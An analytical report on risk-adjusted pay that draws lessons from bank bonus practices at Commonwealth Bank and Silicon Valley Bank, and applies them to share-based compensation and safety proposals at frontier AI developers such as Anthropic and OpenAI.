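The Federal Reserve thought discretion could cover risks that were hard to measure, but it saw two problems. Managers find it difficult to apply their judgement consistently, and risk is only one of the things they consider. For example, a manager could cut a 2 million bonus by 20% because of risk, then raise it by 25% because the trader had won market share, which would bring it back to 2 million.

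To prevent this, the Federal Reserve wanted firms to have several controls:

- Written policies that guide managers in adjusting bonuses for risk, and training in how to use them.
- A record of each decision, so that auditors can check whether managers followed the policies.
- Advice from risk staff whose own pay doesn't depend on the business they oversee.
- Regular reports to the board comparing the bonuses the firm paid with how the risks turned out.

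Most firms had no written policies on risk adjustments when the review began. Existing policies on bonus decisions were often unclear about how much weight to give risk. Most firms were still working on their policies in 2011. Most were also at an early stage in developing reports that compare bonuses with outcomes. Without these reports, a board can't tell whether its managers ever use their discretion.

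The review mainly assessed whether firms had sensible procedures, and the Federal Reserve expected to need some years to learn whether the procedures worked. JPMorgan's London office broke its risk limits three months after the report came out. Better procedures didn't guarantee restraint, though one trading loss doesn't show that they failed in general.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In August 2017 AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime agency, sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender, for repeatedly breaching laws against money laundering. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, then commissioned a panel to investigate the bank. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018), gives unusually detailed figures on how the bank used its discretion over bonuses.

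The bank had the power to cut bonuses. Since 2015 it had given every employee eligible for an annual bonus (24,185 people in 2017) a separate rating for how they managed risk. Employees who fully met the requirements kept their whole bonus, and those who didn't meet them got no bonus. If an employee was rated "partially met", a manager could cut the bonus by any amount or not at all. The board decided on cuts for the chief executive and other top executives. It could also cancel their deferred pay, but it couldn't recover bonuses already paid.

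| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who lost some or all of their bonus because of risk | 281 | 1,027 |
| Staff rated "partially met" who lost nothing | 457 | 382 |
| Share of staff rated "partially met" who lost nothing | 62% | 27% |

In 2015/16, 207 of the 281 cuts took 10% of the bonus or less. Even if all 207 had taken exactly 10% and the other 74 had taken the whole bonus, the average cut for the 738 people rated "partially met" would have been less than 13%. The true average must have been lower, because only a few cuts were that severe. In the two-trade example, the expected cut has to exceed 47% to change the trader's choice. The 13% also applies only to people whose failings the bank had already noticed.

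Senior staff fared better than junior staff. In 2015/16, no general manager or more senior employee rated "partially met" lost any pay because of that rating. In the same period, internal auditors, APRA and outside reviewers were all reporting weaknesses in the bank's controls.

The board was just as reluctant to cut the top executives' bonuses. In early August 2017, just before the lawsuit became public, its compensation committee rated the executives "partially met". It proposed cutting each bonus by 10% for long-standing problems and by a further 10 to 25% for specific failures, including weak controls against money laundering. The chief executive would still have received a bonus of about 85% of his salary. The panel thought the committee already knew enough to make larger cuts. After AUSTRAC announced its case, the board cancelled all the executives' bonuses for the year.

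The panel found several reasons for the earlier leniency. The bank was reluctant to cut anyone's pay without evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, reasoning that its staff generally meant well. Before 2016/17, the executives' risk ratings were based largely on their own self-assessments. The chief risk officer's papers listed incidents but contained no recommendations about pay. The executives also generally received similar bonuses whatever their individual ratings.

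Lower-level managers had no guidance on how much to cut bonuses. The panel found no evidence that the board had received or asked for figures on how often those managers made cuts. When the panel asked for the figures, the bank couldn't supply all of them.

Many of the bank's staff seem to have doubted that it would penalise profitable risk-taking. In a survey, more than 90% agreed that their performance objectives encouraged them to manage risk well, but only about half agreed that the bank penalised people for taking unacceptable risks even when the risks led to a sale or saved money. The survey asked about beliefs, so it can't show that anyone took a risk because of them, but it is rare direct evidence of what employees expect, which is the last condition for deterrence.

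The main failure at Commonwealth Bank was that the committee was unwilling to act, even though it knew about the weak controls and had the power to respond. The cuts it did make were also too small, and the survey suggests that both failures weakened staff's expectation of pay cuts.

In 2016, before APRA's panel identified the problem, shareholders voted against the bank's pay report, complaining that the board used its discretion in an opaque way and that bonuses didn't reflect executives' responsibility for risk failures. The bank responded by relying more on numbers, raising the weight of financial results in the chief executive's annual bonus from 40% to 60%. The panel warned that this could give financial results too much influence if the separate adjustment for risk wasn't working.

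APRA raised Commonwealth Bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success ‘Dulled Senses,’ APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). The inquiry panel wanted the board to give managers clear guidance on the size of cuts and to review figures on how they used it. It also wanted the chief risk officer to give the board a full assessment of each top executive. Commonwealth Bank's *CBA receives APRA endorsement for plan to address recommendations of Prudential Inquiry* (2018) announced a plan covering all 35 of the panel's recommendations. The bank had also told APRA how the findings would affect the pay of current and former executives.

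The bank considered a minimum bonus cut, for example 10%, for anyone rated "partially met". This would require a cut even from managers who never made one. But a 10% cut would be far too small to deter the trader in the two-trade example. The panel called a minimum a step in the right direction and thought managers also needed fuller criteria.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

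Silicon Valley Bank based its executives' pay through 2022 on short-term earnings and returns to shareholders, with no measure of risk, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure. The compensation committee could still adjust pay. A week before the bank failed, it told shareholders that risk management was a "key component of compensation decisions", according to Bank Director's *What Silicon Valley Bank's Failure Means for Incentive Compensation* (2023). But the specific measures it listed were return on equity, shareholder return and the share price.

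The table lists the warnings the bank received alongside its pay decisions. The dates come mainly from two other parts of the review, the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* and *Additional Topics*.

| Date | Warning | Decision on pay |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Supervisors criticise how the bank manages liquidity, in six findings | |
| Bonuses for 2021 | Executives miss their goal of building a risk programme suited to a large bank | No reduction |
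| May 2022 | Supervisors call the risk programme ineffective and criticise the board's oversight | |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank's management rating | Board proposes to include risk in bonus decisions |
| January 2023 | | Committee approves bonuses for 2022 |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails | Several executives and other staff receive cash bonuses |

In its May 2022 letter to the bank's board, the Federal Reserve (2022) wrote that bonus decisions hadn't meaningfully taken account of weaknesses that the bank's own risk staff and regulators had found.

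Silicon Valley Bank's compensation committee knew that the risk programme was weak. Its chair told supervisors that it had decided against cutting bonuses because executives already earned less than their peers and might leave. The GAO's pay figures for 2022 only partly support this. Median pay for top executives other than the chief executive was $3.2 million, compared with $3.9 million at seven similar banks. But the chief executive earned $9.9 million, slightly more than the $9.2 million median at those banks. The committee may have used different banks for comparison, and its decision concerned an earlier year. Still, if these figures are a fair guide, fear of losing underpaid executives was a poor reason not to cut the chief executive's bonus.

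The committee also lacked information. It relied entirely on the chief executive's recommendations for other executives' pay and never saw the evaluations behind them. The bank had been failing its own liquidity stress tests since July 2022, but management didn't properly highlight its liquidity problems to the full board until November. The chief risk officer was supposed to help design or review pay, according to the GAO, but the post was vacant from April to December 2022.

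The committee therefore lacked some of the information it needed, but that can't explain why it didn't cut executives' pay for weaknesses it knew about. It was also unwilling to do so, for the reason the chair gave. Executives who had missed their risk goal in 2021 without losing any pay had little reason to expect a cut for 2022.

At the end of 2022 the chief executive's remaining shares were worth about $22.8 million, far more than his $1.5 million bonus for that year, but he would lose their value only if the bank collapsed. If he put the chance of that at 5% a year, his expected loss was about $1.1 million. A rule that cancelled his bonus for neglecting risk would have cost him more than that, and it would have applied whether or not the bank failed.

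The Federal Reserve thought stronger rules on pay, or stricter enforcement of existing ones, might have reduced the risks the bank took. Its own supervisors had done little to enforce the existing rules. They hadn't done a separate examination of the bank's pay practices since 2017, and a 2019 examination of the bank's governance missed the weaknesses they found in 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal memorandum of understanding to make the bank fix them. The draft would have required the bank to keep pay consistent with its goals for managing risk, but the bank failed before supervisors delivered it (Federal Reserve, 2023). In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors for failing to hold senior leaders accountable and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

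Adding a risk measure to the bonus formula might not have been enough. At Signature Bank, which also failed in March 2023, 34% of executives' annual bonuses depended on nonfinancial goals that included prudent risk management. Tying bonuses to return on equity may also be less harmful than the Federal Reserve's account suggests. The GAO cites a study of banks from 2006 to 2018 in which those that tied more pay to return on equity had lower risk. This correlation across many banks doesn't rule out harm at one growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank was.

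### How typical these cases are

Researchers and regulators study troubled banks much more than sound ones. Suppose that 100 banks rarely cut bonuses and five of them fail. An investigator who looks only at those five may conclude that they failed because they rarely cut bonuses, even though the 95 survivors rarely cut them either. The GAO's comparison avoids part of this problem by including banks that survived, but it covers how banks designed executives' pay, not how often boards reduced it.

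In 2017, APRA reviewed pay at a sample of the large financial institutions it supervises, most of which weren't in crisis. It found that they rarely cut an individual executive's pay because of risk, but did so more regularly for junior staff. Some boards received poor or incomplete papers for these decisions. Commonwealth Bank's leniency towards its executives therefore seems to have been common among large Australian institutions, although the panel judged its pay practices to be among the weaker ones.

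A bank may cut few bonuses because the threat of cuts works. If employees believed it completely, nobody would take the forbidden risks and the bank would never have to cut a bonus. Commonwealth Bank's figures are better evidence of leniency than a simple count because they cover only people the bank itself had judged to have fallen short. Perfect deterrence can't explain why 62% of them lost nothing. The panel acknowledged that some may have had a good excuse or been disciplined in another way, but it thought there were too many for the threat to remain credible.

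The GAO reviewed US supervisors' records for 21 large banks from 2017 to 2022 and found that supervisors had examined executive pay at only 15 of them. They raised ten formal concerns about it, at eight banks. These figures count supervisors' objections, and poor pay practices may have been more or less common. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors raised no such concern until about nine months before it failed.

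Boards do sometimes make large cuts. Commonwealth Bank cancelled its top executives' bonuses for 2016/17, and Transocean had done the same in 2009 after deaths on its rigs. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo took back tens of millions of dollars or years of pay from those they held responsible. But in each case the board acted after the harm or the publicity. Such cuts can still deter others who expect the board to do the same again, and the panel thought Commonwealth Bank's decision could set such a precedent.

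An earlier cut at Commonwealth Bank is the closest thing to a counter-example. In October 2016 APRA wrote to the board about weaknesses in the bank's computer systems. The letter was the first account to put the separate problems together. Without waiting for a disaster, the board proposed cutting the bonuses of the two executives responsible by 25%, and managers made more cuts throughout their division. But a 25% cut wouldn't deter the trader in the two-trade example.

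The number of cuts across the whole bank also more than tripled between 2015/16 and 2016/17, although the rules for rating staff had hardly changed. This time, a fair share of the cuts fell on senior staff. The panel suggested that press attention to the executives' bonuses may have driven the increase, along with new evidence of weak controls in some divisions. Managers had evidently been able to make these cuts all along, and began to do so when they came under outside pressure.

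Supervisors could find out whether sound banks behave differently by comparing banks before one of them fails. Any bank that gives its staff a separate risk rating could report how many people received a poor one, how many of them lost pay, and how much they lost. Commonwealth Bank's board could have asked for the same figures in 2016, when more than half of the staff with a poor rating were keeping their entire bonus.

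## How AI developers pay their staff and which banking methods fit

Banks' methods for adjusting pay assume that the firm makes a profit each year and pays part of it out as bonuses. Frontier AI developers pay their staff mainly in shares, so staff gain when investors value the company more highly, whether or not it makes a profit.

OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in share awards in 2025, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The awards came to about 46% of its revenue. Google's average award before it listed in 2004 was about a sixth as large, after adjusting for inflation. Some OpenAI researchers and engineers also received one-off awards of several million dollars in August 2025, according to CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*. Shares made up about two-thirds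 of pay at OpenAI's London office that year, judging by figures from its British accounts in Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*.

Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors. Dagens PS reports that current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, when investors valued the company at $500 billion. Five months later, investors valued it at $852 billion. Anthropic let selected shareholders, including staff, sell about $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The sellers got $25.91 a share, less than a third of Anthropic's listing price that November.

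OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an exception. He owns no shares in the company and earned $76,001 in 2024. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier this year. Altman now says he should have taken Brockman's advice and accepted shares.

### Anthropic's listing documents

*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted its listing documents confidentially in June 2026. The company doesn't plan to list before 2027. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, counting only issued shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching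 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The table shows what three Anthropic executives received in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Restricted stock units (RSUs) are promises to give an employee shares once certain conditions are met. Options let an employee buy shares at a price fixed in advance.

| 2025 pay, in millions of dollars | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Krishna Rao, finance chief |
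|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RSUs | 9.26 | 9.26 | 0 |
| Options | 4.03 | 4.03 | 0 |
| Other, including security and a share buyback | 4.01 | 2.46 | 0.01 |
| Total | 17.96 | 16.41 | 0.72 |

These items add up to each executive's total, so none of the totals includes an annual cash bonus. Rao's low figure is misleading because he received options on 14 million shares when he joined in 2024.

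One-twelfth of the Amodeis' 2025 RSUs were due to vest in February 2026 and the rest in quarterly instalments, but none could vest until Anthropic listed. Awards from 2026 carry the same kind of condition, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* describes as "performance-based". A listing is weak evidence of how safely anyone ran the company. Now that Anthropic has listed, the Amodeis only have to stay there to collect their shares. The 2026 awards are also much larger. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each of the Amodeis received about 2.9 million more RSUs, worth about $244 million at the listing price.

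Press accounts of the prospectus mention no power to cancel shares after a safety failure, though the prospectus may include one. The accounts do describe severance terms under which the Amodeis would, in specified circumstances, get up to two years' salary and have some of their shares vest early. If someone took over the company, Rao's unvested options could also vest early, a benefit worth about $134 million at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express.

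As a listed company, Anthropic now falls under the SEC's Rule 10D-1, which requires companies to recover executives' excess bonuses after correcting their accounts. The rule would rarely affect awards like these, which vest with time, because their size doesn't depend on the accounts.

Anthropic's board may be freer than a bank's to adopt pay terms that shareholders dislike. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. The company must also balance shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects.

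Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX, which also develops AI models, depend on performance. Gerut reports that he receives 1.3 billion shares only if the company reaches set market values and meets other goals, including, for one award, a human colony on Mars. The laboratory experiments on bankers' bonuses found that very high targets can encourage gambling.

### Waiting for shares and losing them

New staff at OpenAI once had to stay for 12 months before any of their shares vested. The company cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and later dropped it, reportedly to encourage risk-taking (The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*). The reported aim was to encourage staff to attempt ambitious projects that could fail, not to launch more dangerous products. New staff had worried that OpenAI might lay them off before they received any shares, and that worry may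 discourage people from taking on such projects.

Dropping the 12-month wait before shares start to vest reduces what a new employee has to lose. Suppose someone receives $6 million of shares that vest quarterly over four years. After nine months, all $6 million is still unvested if there is a wait, but without one, $1.1 million already belongs to the employee. This difference could affect safety much only if the company had a way to cancel unvested shares for carelessness, but dropping the wait also means that a new employee who resigns over a safety concern gives up less money.

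Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety in September 2026 after four months. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left with none of his Anthropic shares because the company had a six-month wait for them. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

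His resignation shows that a wait doesn't keep everyone from leaving, but not how many people with similar worries stayed until their shares vested. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares.

OpenAI once had much more power over departing staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that they would lose all their vested shares unless they accepted terms that restricted what they could disclose and banned them from criticising the company. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision. According to The Hindu, he also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was correcting its exit paperwork.

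The provision worked like a clawback, but a refusal to keep quiet triggered it. It could have silenced people even if OpenAI never used it. A researcher with $3 million of vested shares who saw a 10% chance of losing them would face an expected loss of $300,000 from refusing to sign. Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future AI systems, still spoke out. He announced his departure that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

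Bank regulators mostly worry that firms will use their powers to recover pay too little. Outsiders may depend on an AI developer's staff to tell them about dangers, so a developer that used these powers against critics could do more harm than one that never used them. The risk is greatest when the grounds for recovery are vague, such as "conduct harmful to the company", because managers could apply them to a public warning.

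### What companies reward

Staff want promotion as well as shares. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 American product managers, who set a software team's priorities and prepare its products for release. One complained that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff", so holding a product back could mean missing out on them. Others described a conflict between achieving the short-term results their companies measured and preventing later harm.

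The researchers also surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, mostly in the US and Britain. When asked what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, 37% chose a lack of incentives, while 77% said it was unclear what responsibility meant. Nearly half had taken steps to protect private data, but only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had tested one by attacking it to find weaknesses.

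People who reported clear incentives for responsible use were more likely to have carried out audits and several other checks. The link was strongest for audits, which take time and other people's help. There was no reliable link for protecting data or documenting how a system worked, which staff can often do alone. This pattern fits the idea that rewards matter most for safety work that takes more time and help, but the survey can't show whether the incentives led to the checks. A company that cares about safety may both reward audits and hire people who would do them anyway.

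Many of those surveyed worked in industries such as retail and manufacturing, so the results may not apply to frontier AI developers. The product managers tended to see themselves as applying standards that senior leaders had set. If they are right, penalising only them would miss the people who decide how much priority to give safety.

Companies that link executives' pay to AI mostly reward adopting it or building the skills to use it, and few reward financial results from it. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026, the filings in which listed American companies report executive pay. Only 58 linked pay to AI. Of those, 12% had a specific AI measure, 60% included AI in a broader goal and 28% considered it when judging individual executives.

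One industrial company replaced an environmental and social measure with one for AI adoption, worth about 5% of the annual bonus. Another company, by contrast, judges an executive partly on setting rules for AI use and managing its risks. Haggerty warns that executives can be paid for meeting a target to introduce AI tools even if hardly anyone uses them. Most of these companies buy AI instead of developing it, so the review shows what boards in general choose to reward but is weak evidence about frontier developers.

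### Whether there is a bonus pool to adjust

A bank can deduct a risk charge from profit before it sets the bonus pool, but an AI developer may have no profit to deduct it from. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A pool of 10% of each quarter's operating profit would have fallen from $97 million to zero, no matter how carefully staff behaved.

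The closest equivalent to a bonus pool is the value of the new shares a company awards each year, about $6 billion at OpenAI in 2025. A company can reduce someone's next award just as a bank can reduce a bonus, and the employee loses more if the share price rises. If Anthropic had halved Dario Amodei's RSUs in 2025, he would have lost RSUs worth $4.6 million at the time and about $71 million at the listing price.

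Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has at least 231 million shares, worth about $19 billion at the listing price. Cancelling Amodei's whole 2025 award would have cost him less than 1% of that. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges aren't binding. Adjusting new awards is likely to have more effect on people who joined recently and own much less.

Suppose an engineer usually gets $1.5 million of new shares a year and would get another $200,000 for launching a product on time. She can meet the deadline only by skipping a safety test. If the company withholds just the extra $200,000 when it catches her, she loses nothing by skipping the test. If it withholds the whole year's award, she loses $1.5 million compared with launching late if she is caught, and gains $200,000 if she isn't. Skipping the test then pays on average only if the chance of getting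 caught is below about 12% (0.2 ÷ 1.7).

This applies the gate from bank and safety scorecards to shares. It doesn't require a profit or an estimate of the harm, but somebody has to check whether staff ran the tests, and the tests have to be useful.

### Whether risk has a price

Banks can estimate the expected loss on a loan from the defaults of many similar loans, but AI developers have no such record for the worst harms their products could cause. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An insurance premium would have given the company an outside estimate of the cost of this risk to deduct when setting pay.

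A crude charge of 2% of the maximum possible loss could work for the two-trade example, but it doesn't work for AI models. If a new model could cause up to $10 trillion of damage, the charge would be $200 billion, about six times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company that applied the charge would never launch anything. It could avoid the charge by deciding that a particular model couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the staff who wanted to launch the model would have a strong reason to influence that decision.

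Smaller harms are easier to price. A developer can estimate what it would cost to compensate customers after a data leak and improve the estimate as incidents accumulate. Risk charges may therefore be useful for fairly common failures. For rare disasters, a company has to reward precautions instead, as Microsoft does to a small extent with security. The survey of product managers suggests that defining those precautions would be a large part of the work.

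Paying employees in shares cannot replace a risk charge, because each employee bears only a small part of any loss in the company's value, as a trader at a large bank does. If an accident cut the value of a $1.1 trillion company by $10 billion, an engineer with $5 million of unvested shares would lose about $45,000.

### Whether harm appears while the company still holds the pay

Unvested shares resemble a bank's deferred bonuses, but at Anthropic and OpenAI they appear to serve mainly to retain staff. Published accounts give no sign that employees lose these shares for causing harm, unless the company dismisses them. Dismissal is a weaker threat to Anthropic's executives, because under their severance terms some of their shares can vest early if they lose their jobs without good cause.

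A company could add malus terms, but it would need to discover failures before the awards vest. If the Amodeis' 2025 RSUs vest in equal quarterly instalments, half will have vested by May 2027 and all by November 2028. Many staff have less at stake than the size of their awards suggests. IBTimes UK reports that about $50 billion of Anthropic's $98 billion in outstanding options had vested by the end of June 2026.

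The listing also makes it easier to turn shares into cash. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling all their shares, and the co-founders up to a year, but other staff could sell up to 10% of theirs on the first day. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the co-founders together sold 23.6 million shares in the offering itself for nearly $2 billion. The waiting periods, like the retention periods that British regulators abolished, don't help a company penalise anyone.

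Some harm would appear soon enough for malus to work. If a new model helps criminals break into computers, the developer may find out within weeks. Other harm could take years to appear, for example if staff train a model carelessly and the flaw does damage only after many companies depend on it. British regulators could look at how long past banking failures took to come to light. AI developers have a much shorter history, and their products change so quickly that old cases may be a poor guide.

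### Whether any pay would survive the worst outcomes

Malus and clawback depend on the company still existing after a disaster and its staff still having something to lose. Suppose skipping the safety test adds a 1% chance of a disaster, and the engineer has $5 million of unvested shares. The table covers only her pay, not the other things she cares about.

| If the disaster happens | Her loss | Average cost to her of skipping the test |
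|---|---|---|
| It costs the company $10 billion | $45,000 | $450 |
| It costs the company $10 billion, and the company cancels her unvested shares | $5 million | $50,000 |
| It makes the company's shares worthless | $5 million | $50,000 |
| It makes the shares worthless, and the company cancels them | $5 million | $50,000 |

Malus makes a large difference when the company survives, but none when the shares are already worthless. In every case, the average cost is far below the $200,000 she earns by launching on time. To deter her, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million (200,000 ÷ 0.01), four times what she has at stake.

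If an AI company collapsed but the rest of society carried on, money that staff had already taken out would keep its value, as it did for executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have sold equity, so the same could happen there. A clawback could recover that money only if the terms of the awards already allowed for it. Proving who was responsible would be harder than at a bank, where trades are recorded under a trader's name, because many teams work on the same AI model.

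Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If it did, nobody would be left to enforce a clawback. An engineer who shares that belief already has a much stronger reason to be careful than any bonus, because her own life is at risk, and one who doesn't share it won't expect the penalty. A company can avoid this problem by withholding new shares when an engineer skips a test, because she loses them whether or not a disaster follows.

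## Proposals to make pay at AI developers reflect risk

The AI safety measures that governments and companies have agreed on barely cover pay. American law requires listed companies to recover some bonuses after they correct their accounts, but this has little to do with safety. The EU's code of practice for AI developers mentions incentives but is voluntary, as is the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The more detailed proposals come from individuals and are not binding.

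### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as major accidents and attacks on infrastructure. One way to comply is to sign a code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers these risks, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Measure 8.3 of the chapter calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture and lists seven possible signs of one. One sign is that incentives for staff who assess and reduce risks "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking" and encourage unbiased assessments. Two others are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about risks.

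Since these are only examples, a company could follow Measure 8.3 without changing anyone's pay. The EU's rules for banks are much stricter, because they require banks to defer a minimum share of bonuses for a minimum number of years.

It is also unclear whose incentives count. Suppose a company pays its safety team a fixed salary but gives its head of product $20 million of shares for launching a model on time. The company could argue that it has done what the measure suggests, because the head of product isn't on the safety team. A regulator could reply that the head of product's incentives matter too, because the same chapter suggests making the heads of research and product responsible for managing their models' risks. The EU's AI Office could raise the question, since it can ask companies for records of how they follow the code.

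METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into a policy that a developer could adapt. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. The most useful part for pay may be the framework's list of when the developer would retest a model, such as before giving it new tools or letting new teams use it. A company could check whether managers ran these tests and withhold shares from those who didn't. METR says it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

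### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes four commitments:

- Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
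- An independent board committee that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the accord's four points concerns pay. In the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, companies promise to fix problems but face no penalty for causing them. Trump called the accord morally binding. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026).

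The accord could still help a company that wanted to link pay to safety. The outside evaluator could confirm that a failure had happened, and the board committee could report it to the people who set pay. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. Executives whose pay depended on an auditor's findings would have a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

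Anthropic's compensation committee already shares a member with its safety and risk committee. Vas Narasimhan chairs the compensation committee, according to Financial Express, and is one of two members of the safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. He should therefore hear about the kinds of risk that Silicon Valley Bank's compensation committee might have missed. Knowing about risks may not be enough, since Commonwealth Bank's compensation committee knew about serious failings and still proposed small cuts to pay.

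### Paying risk evaluators in cash

An evaluator who tests a new model for dangers usually owns shares in the company that built it. If she owns $5 million in shares and her warning lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $250,000. Some critics therefore want AI companies to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares wouldn't cost much. If OpenAI had 50 evaluators and paid each $1.5 million a year in cash instead of its average share award, it would spend $75 million a year, about 1% of the value of the shares it awards annually.

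Defenders of share awards reply that a warning is more convincing when it costs the evaluator money. Colleagues may also take a warning more seriously from someone with the same stake in the company as they have. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and owning shares makes evaluators slower to raise an alarm.

| | Evaluator with cash pay | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the model is dangerous | 90% | 50% |
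| Chance of an alarm if the model is safe | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous after an alarm | 33% | 74% |

If the company's leaders stop a launch only when they think the model is more likely dangerous than not, they will ignore the evaluator paid in cash and listen to the one with shares. But the evaluator with shares keeps quiet about half of the dangerous models.

The company could instead decide in advance that any alarm delays the launch until a second team has checked the model. With cash pay, the second team would check 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones, compared with 50% and 2% with share pay. If the checks are reasonably cheap, cash pay is better. A company can adopt a rule like this, but it can't easily discover warnings that evaluators withhold.

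Evaluators rarely make the final decision on a launch, however. If a delay lowers Anthropic's share price by 5%, a co-founder with $19 billion of shares loses nearly $1 billion. The chair of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors gets a fixed fee, but Financial Express reports that from 2027 outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares and $100,000 in cash. The outside directors' financial stake in a launch will be small compared with the founders', but it will grow every year.

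### Shares that pay only if AI turns out well

A company could also give staff shares that pay out only if AI greatly improves the world without causing a catastrophe. The aim is to make employees care about the long-term outcome instead of the next launch, but whether this works depends heavily on the exact payout condition. The table uses made-up probabilities to compare two ways of running a company, for an award of $5 million.

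| | Cautious plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly improves the world | 40% | 50% |
| Little changes | 58% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
| Average payout if the award requires a great improvement | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Average payout if the award only requires no catastrophe | $4.9 million | $4.5 million |

An award that requires a great improvement favours the fast plan, because it pays nothing whether little changes or a catastrophe happens. A bonus that can't fall below zero has the same problem. An award that pays unless there is a catastrophe favours the cautious plan.

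Even with the better condition, an ordinary engineer has little influence over the outcome. If her work shifts the company one-thousandth of the way from the fast plan to the cautious one, her average payout rises by only $400. The idea therefore suits the few executives who choose between the plans. Somebody would also have to decide, perhaps ten years later, whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Staff would want other pay in the meantime.

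### Protecting pay during a pause

A company may need to stop developing a model that turns out to be dangerous. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the engineers who build the most capable models have a lot to lose from such a pause and could leave for a competitor. If they left, the company would be weaker and the competitor would develop its models faster, so the company's leaders have a strong reason never to pause.

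The post suggests warning staff early if a pause looks likely, planning other work for them, and offering paid leave to those who are unhappy. A reply adds that companies should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, because a share of future profits would lose much of its value. Another reply suggests giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project they would join if a pause began.

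If a pause cut the share price by 20%, 500 engineers with $5 million of shares each would lose $1 million apiece, and compensating them would cost $500 million. Compensating all employees would cost far more. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock units, according to IBTimes UK. That is roughly $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September, and 20% of the total is $4.7 billion.

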